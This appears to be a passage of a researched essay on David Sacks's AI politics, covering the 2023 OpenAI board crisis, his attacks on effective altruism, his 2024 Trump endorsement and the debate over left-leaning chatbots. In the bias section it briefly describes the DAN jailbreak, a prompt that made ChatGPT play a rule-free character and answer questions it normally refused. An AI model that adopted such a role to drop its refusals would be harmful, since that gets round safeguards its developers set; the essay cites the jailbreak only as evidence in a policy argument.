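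The letter also damages Sacks's case, because it means that OpenAI never really tested control by people without a financial interest. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but a workforce paid partly in shares made that power unusable. In June 2023 Altman had offered the same power as a reason to trust OpenAI, saying it was important that the board could fire him. "On paper, the board had the power," Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, told DailyAI, but in fact much of it lay with Altman, the employees and Microsoft. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* took the episode as proof that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Toner and McCauley drew a lesson from the five-day crisis that was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably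 govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments must therefore regulate them.

His conclusion is correct if he means that no corporate form can make a model behave as intended, since that is an engineering problem. But OpenAI's structure had a narrower purpose, which was to give people without shares the authority to stop a release or dismiss a chief executive. A board of founders and investors would have the same authority but also a financial reason not to use it.

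### When he attacked effective altruism by name

Other people quickly blamed effective altruism for the crisis. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared Altman's fall with that of Sam Bankman-Fried a year before. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, faulted the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. But the post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, on the movement's own forum, noted that only two of the four directors who remained after the firing had ties to it. Those two could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and Sutskever had compiled the memos.

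Sacks did not make Khosla's mistake. His weekend post did not mention effective altruism, and he did not name it in E155 either, although Toner's and McCauley's connections to it were common knowledge by then. The show had criticised the movement a year earlier, after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed. Summify's *E104* records a suggestion that the philosophy had helped Bankman-Fried launder his reputation, but does not identify the speaker, so the remark cannot be attributed to Sacks.

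The earliest attack by name that is clearly Sacks's comes from a late May 2025 episode of All-In, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, when he was already in the White House. He had probably made others before, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote shortly afterwards that Sacks made such accusations all the time.

Sacks described a network centred on effective altruism, former Biden officials and Anthropic. He said that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz paid for it through Open Philanthropy, and that the many organisations it funded were fronts for one ideology. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed the grants, was married to a co-founder of Anthropic, the sister of its chief executive Dario Amodei. Two of Biden's AI officials had gone to work at Anthropic. According to Sacks, the network's aim was "global compute governance", meaning national and then international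 control over the chips that train AI. He called the funders committed leftists who wanted as much government as possible, and said they frightened the public to get it, first with bioweapons, then with superintelligence and now with unemployment.

Some of the connections are real, and Sacks left out one that bears directly on 2023. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. But when Sacks said that Karnofsky handed out Open Philanthropy's money, Karnofsky had already left, in 2024, and was working at Anthropic. The marriage and the hirings show that these people knew one another and often agreed, but not that anyone was insincere. Sacks did allege insincerity about China. He said that former Biden staff and allied groups, who opposed selling AI chips to the Gulf states, were posing as China hawks to win over Republicans. He called this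 "a convenient rebranding" of what he saw as their real aim, restricting computing power. But he accepted that their fear of AI itself was genuine. When Palihapitiya suggested that Anthropic believed its warnings only while raising money, Sacks answered that he thought "they believe it all the time".

By November 2025 Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. Fortune reported that he put its funding at $1 billion and named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried was by then in prison, and his charitable fund had closed three years earlier.

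Sacks's 2023 and 2025 arguments share a suspicion of people who say they act for humanity, but little else. In 2023 he objected that nobody could predict what directors who did not seek profit would do. By 2025 he thought he knew exactly what such people wanted, and he attributed to them a political party and a plan. Anthropic fits the earlier argument badly because, as a for-profit company with investors, it should have been predictable in the way he approved of.

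### The reply, and the risk they agree on

Mowshowitz, who shares the worry about existential risk, rejected most of this. He wrote that neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic had called for a pause in AI, that Amodei wanted America to stay ahead of China, and that Anthropic employed Republican policy staff too. He also argued that polls showed real public unease about AI, and that the venture capital firms and Meta had spent far more on lobbying than everyone worried about the technology combined. His claim about a pause described 2025, more than a year before Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together.

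He also noticed that the hosts repeatedly conceded that existential risk from AI was real, and he offered to talk with them on that basis. Sacks had said there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and that he thought about it all the time, but he objected to treating it as the only danger. He put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30% and existential risk much lower, and he feared that regulation would make a Chinese win more likely by slowing American companies.

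Mowshowitz disputed both figures but called the position reasonable. He added that one outcome was much worse than the other, which a comparison of percentages leaves out. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5%, and that it would be ten times as bad as a Chinese victory. Taking the Chinese victory as one unit of harm, the expected losses are:

- existential catastrophe: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5
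- Chinese victory: 0.30 × 1 = 0.3

The numbers are invented, and someone who thinks the catastrophe is much less likely than 5% will get the opposite result. A larger expected loss also doesn't justify every rule meant to prevent the catastrophe, since a rule may do little good.

Sacks himself said that none of Biden's regulations would have prevented the existential risks under discussion. Many people who worry about those risks would agree, since the 2023 order mainly required reports, but they would see that as a reason for stronger rules.

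## The Trump endorsement and how much AI had to do with it

Sacks endorsed Donald Trump on 6 June 2024, seven months after attacking Biden's AI order on All-In. He gave four reasons, and AI was not one of them. The next day he complained on television that Biden was trying to overregulate AI, but he mentioned crypto first. His move towards Trump's side of the Republican Party had begun in 2021 with a quarrel over speech on social media, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out.

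### Donations and candidates

Sacks gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney in 2012 and $33,400 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Jacobin's *Tech Turncoats* (2024) puts the Clinton gift at $70,000. The smaller figure was the most one person could give a national party committee in a year, so it may be part of a larger donation. Sacks later dismissed the Clinton gift as a favour to a friend who was holding a fundraiser. His wife, Jacqueline, gave $50,000 to Trump in the same election. Sacks sat out the 2020 race.

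A few days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Sacks said on All-In that Trump had come to "an ignominious end in American politics". He also said Trump had "disqualified himself" from running for national office again. Facebook and Twitter banned Trump the same week. *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), George Packer's profile in The Atlantic, describes how Sacks then stopped calling Trump a threat to democracy and turned on the "Big Tech oligarchs" who had silenced Trump. By 2022 Sacks was calling himself a populist and saying that the next successful Republican would have to defend working people's right to speak and earn a living against the technology companies.

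By Jacobin's count, Sacks gave $180,000 to the campaign to recall Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, which failed in 2021. He gave almost $2 million to national candidates in 2022 and 2023, most of it to support J.D. Vance, a former venture capitalist who won a Senate seat in Ohio. One of the few Democrats he backed was Congressman Ro Khanna, who had objected when Twitter blocked links to a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

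In May 2023 Sacks helped Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, launch his presidential campaign in a live Twitter audio broadcast that kept failing. He also co-hosted fundraisers for Vivek Ramaswamy, another Republican candidate, and for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who first challenged Biden as a Democrat and then ran as an independent. All three were sceptical of American aid to Ukraine, which Bloomberg Businessweek called probably Sacks's most prominent cause. He preferred DeSantis to Trump because Trump "just gives his political enemies so much to work with", a complaint about tactics that was much weaker than the one he had made in January 2021.

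DeSantis withdrew in January 2024. Vance had meanwhile spent months lobbying Silicon Valley investors on Trump's behalf, and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called the dinner at Sacks's house the "crown jewel" of that effort.

Three weeks before the dinner, on the day his AI chat product opened to the public, Sacks gave an interview on stage in San Francisco. He did not endorse a candidate but told Silicon Valley to "think really hard about who it wants to vote for". Axios' *David Sacks* (2024) reported two reasons. One was Biden's proposed 25% tax on unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of unsold assets. Sacks thought it would end Silicon Valley's system of paying people in stock options, although the proposal covered only households worth more than $100 million. The other was crypto, which Trump had just begun to praise. Sacks conceded that this "might have been pandering", but thought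 a candidate who pandered was more likely to do the right thing than one who didn't. Although Sacks was in town to promote his AI business, Axios reported no complaint from him about AI policy.

### The fundraiser and the four grounds

The dinner took place a week after a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies. Palihapitiya, who had given $250,000 towards Biden's 2020 campaign, co-hosted it. Guests paid $50,000, or $300,000 for extras such as a photograph with Trump. Sacks said that about 100 people had brought in $12 million against a target of $5 million, according to The Western Journal's *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump* (2024). Much of the money came from crypto executives. Sacks hoped the event would start what he called a "preference cascade", in which people who had hidden their support for Trump would see others declare theirs and do the same.

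Sacks ended his X post, "Why I'm Backing President Trump", by saying that voters had tried four years each of Trump and Biden, and that "in tech, we call this an A/B test". He wrote that Trump had done better on "economic policy, foreign policy, border policy, and legal fairness". By legal fairness he meant the prosecutions of Trump, which he considered political.

An A/B test is stricter than a comparison of two presidential terms. A company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users over the same period, so any difference in behaviour must come from the page or from chance. Trump and Biden governed at different times, and the pandemic affected their terms differently. American inflation reached 9.1% under Biden in June 2022, but inflation in Britain and the eurozone passed 10% that autumn. Biden's spending may have made American inflation worse, but comparing the two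 terms can't show by how much.

AI fits the test even less well. Sacks had chosen to argue from the two presidents' records, and only Biden had one on generative AI. Trump had signed orders promoting AI in 2019 and 2020, but he left office before ChatGPT existed, so he had no record on the questions Sacks had been arguing about since 2023. The absence of AI from Sacks's four grounds is therefore weaker evidence that he was indifferent to it than it looks.

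Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who had worked with Sacks at PayPal, published a line-by-line rebuttal two weeks later. According to Business Insider's *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman takes aim at venture capitalist David Sacks* (2024), Hoffman compared economic and crime figures from the two administrations and concluded that Sacks was "reading the results backwards". He also pointed out that a jury had convicted Trump and accused Sacks of repeating pro-Putin propaganda about Ukraine. Hoffman accepted the A/B test and disputed only the result, so his reply has the same flaw as the original. Sacks gave no argument in return, but when someone on X mocked Hoffman for needing two weeks, Sacks replied with the "100" emoji.

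The remark about AI came on Fox News the day after the dinner, when the host Laura Ingraham asked what Silicon Valley hoped to gain from Trump. Sacks said the support was "not that transactional". He added that the industry wanted to innovate and that Biden had been "extremely hostile" to crypto and was "already trying to overregulate AI" (Lopez, 2024, *Top Silicon Valley investor predicts 'cascade' of Trump support*). Ingraham had asked about other people's motives, so his answer is only indirect evidence of his own.

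### The complaint about left-wing models

AI became part of Sacks's quarrel over speech early in 2023. All-In (2023) lists a segment on "AI chatbot bias and problems" in the podcast's 17 February episode, E116. All-In Podcast Summary's *Toxic out-of-control trains, regulators, and AI* records that the hosts discussed the "trust and safety layer" OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Social media companies use "trust and safety" for the staff who decide which posts to remove, so the phrase linked chatbots to the argument about Twitter. The summary doesn't attribute this discussion to a particular host, but it does report that Sacks, in an earlier conversation about a train derailment in Ohio, described "elite bureaucracies" that worked together to control the news.

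A model may lean left because of the text it learned from. Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving small language models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and forum posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire moved modestly in the same direction. The company that makes the model can also cause a lean. After the first round of training, it pays people to rate the model's answers and trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. It may also add written instructions and filters. A government could press the company to favour some views.

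The hosts' main evidence was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The character answered questions that ChatGPT normally refused, which showed that the refusals came from something OpenAI had added. The answers did not reveal the model's real opinions, because ChatGPT was playing the character the prompt asked for.

A better test is to compare models before and after the rating stage. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with questions from American opinion surveys. They found that models trained on human ratings had moved towards the answers of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. That supports the suspicion that companies' choices mattered, even if nobody intended the result. OpenAI had published part of its instructions to raters the day before E116. It told raters not to favour any political group, and called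 the biases that appeared anyway "bugs, not features".

The best evidence for the complaint came from Google's Gemini in February 2024. Users who asked for pictures of historical figures got a black George Washington, and the program drew Google co-founder Sergey Brin as Asian, according to Summify. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people and said the fault came from its own tuning, which was meant to show a range of people but made no exception for requests where a range made no sense. Google was trying to correct a bias in the training data, which otherwise tends to make image models draw doctors, for example, as white men.

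There is little sign of government pressure in either case. ChatGPT came out eleven months before Biden's order, which set no rules on a model's opinions. Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to give priority to research on harmful bias, which may have encouraged its engineers, but its explanation of the Gemini pictures did not mention that promise. A clearer case of federal pressure came in July 2025, when Trump, with Sacks as his AI adviser, ordered agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. Capelouto (2025) reported in *Railing against ‘woke AI’ hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says* that Hoffman had warned that April that the campaign against "woke AI" was "detrimental to American success".

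The bias complaint also strengthens the case against licensing. If the government lets only a few companies build powerful models, people who dislike those companies' politics will have fewer alternatives. The complaint made AI a partisan subject, which worries about paperwork had not done, because it turned the way a chatbot responds into another example of the left controlling what people could say.

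### Whether AI moved him

AI policy cannot have started Sacks's political turn. He attacked the social media bans in early 2021, funded Vance in 2022, and helped launch DeSantis's campaign five months before Biden signed the AI order.

AI might still have moved him from opposing Biden to supporting Trump, but the timing also counts against that. Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Sacks did not endorse him until six months later, after Trump had beaten every Republican rival. Sacks told Bloomberg Businessweek about Biden, "I would like for him not to win another term," and said he had been looking at "all the alternatives". By June, Trump was the only alternative with a serious chance of winning.

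His own fullest explanation of the tech industry's shift comes from E152, the episode in which he attacked the order. Palihapitiya had just said that his friends had paused billions of dollars in giving to Democrats and elite colleges. Sacks then read out eight causes he had written down:

1. reckless spending and monetary policy in Washington
2. crime, drugs and homelessness in San Francisco
3. COVID policies that harmed schools and made employees feel entitled to work from home
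4. regulatory capture in Washington and Sacramento, with AI as the example
5. the betrayal of liberal values such as free speech
6. left-wing politicians' harassment of Musk and other "tech visionaries"
7. the excesses of "wokeness"
8. the left's response to the Hamas attack on Israel the month before

Sacks was describing other people, most of whom he thought had moved only from the left to the centre. But his list is telling because he mentioned AI only as an example within the fourth item, even though the hosts had just discussed Biden's AI order. Packer gives a similar mix of causes in NPR Fresh Air's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026), including AI testing, antitrust cases, crypto enforcement and pressure from young employees.

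By contrast, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of the largest venture capital firms, endorsed Trump in July 2024 because of technology, and they recorded a 90-minute podcast to explain why. Horowitz said that "the future of our business" was at stake, along with new technology and America itself, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). They argued that without venture-backed startups to compete with the largest companies, the country's productivity and eventually its military would suffer.

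Andreessen has said they made up their minds after a White House meeting that May, at which officials told them that a few heavily regulated companies would control AI and startups would have no place in it. Former Biden officials told Packer that the officials at the meeting had only predicted what the cost of computing would lead to. "He needed a conversion story," one said. Whichever version is right, Andreessen ties the decision to AI policy, while nothing Sacks said that spring ties his own endorsement to it. Andreessen was also motivated by a fear that Democrats would tax startups out of existence.

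AI was one of several grievances for Sacks, and in June 2024 it was a smaller one than crypto. His politics came before his complaint about AI bias and shaped it, since he had already been saying the same about Twitter and Facebook. His politics explain his view of licensing less well. At a dinner in 2011, Packer heard him ask whether the old economy would "fight back using politics" to stop the internet from disrupting it. In 2023 he feared the same would happen to AI startups. He had held that fear for at least twelve years, during which he donated to both Romney and Clinton.

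Packer prefers a fourth explanation, that Sacks's principles always coincide with his interests. His best example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when Sacks, a lifelong libertarian, demanded that the government protect startups' uninsured deposits. Self-interest fits Sacks's positions on tax, crypto and licensing. But he had nothing obvious to gain from two years of arguing about Ukraine, the subject he pressed hardest.

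### From the fundraiser to the White House

The cascade of support for Trump that Sacks expected did come. The New York Review of Books counted about a dozen other prominent Silicon Valley figures who had declared for Trump, including the investors Joe Lonsdale and Doug Leone, who gave $1 million each to a group supporting him. Musk joined them on 13 July, within an hour of an attempt to assassinate Trump, so the dinner can't explain all of the endorsements. Many others in the industry organised for Kamala Harris after Biden withdrew.

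Trump appeared on All-In two weeks after the dinner. On AI, he talked mainly about electricity. He said the technology experts he had met at Sacks's house had told him they would need enormous amounts of it to lead in AI, and he used this to argue for producing more energy. He did not discuss licensing or the dangers of advanced models. He also promised green cards to foreigners who graduate from American colleges, though his campaign narrowed the offer within hours. Sacks was impressed by Trump's instincts, which he summed up as "let's empower the private sector; let's cut regulations". Earlier that month, Sacks had told Bloomberg Businessweek that a political appointee's life seemed like "a lot of glad-handing". He later said he had never expected to go into government until Trump came on the podcast, according to Fortune (2025).

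In July the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's AI order, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The paragraph covered Sacks's two complaints, about regulation and bias, but Trump had already made both points in Iowa, six months before the endorsement. Sacks spoke at the party's convention that month. He criticized the state of San Francisco's streets and said Biden had provoked Russia into invading Ukraine.

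When Trump announced on 5 December that Sacks would guide policy on AI and crypto, he said Sacks would also protect free speech online and steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship".
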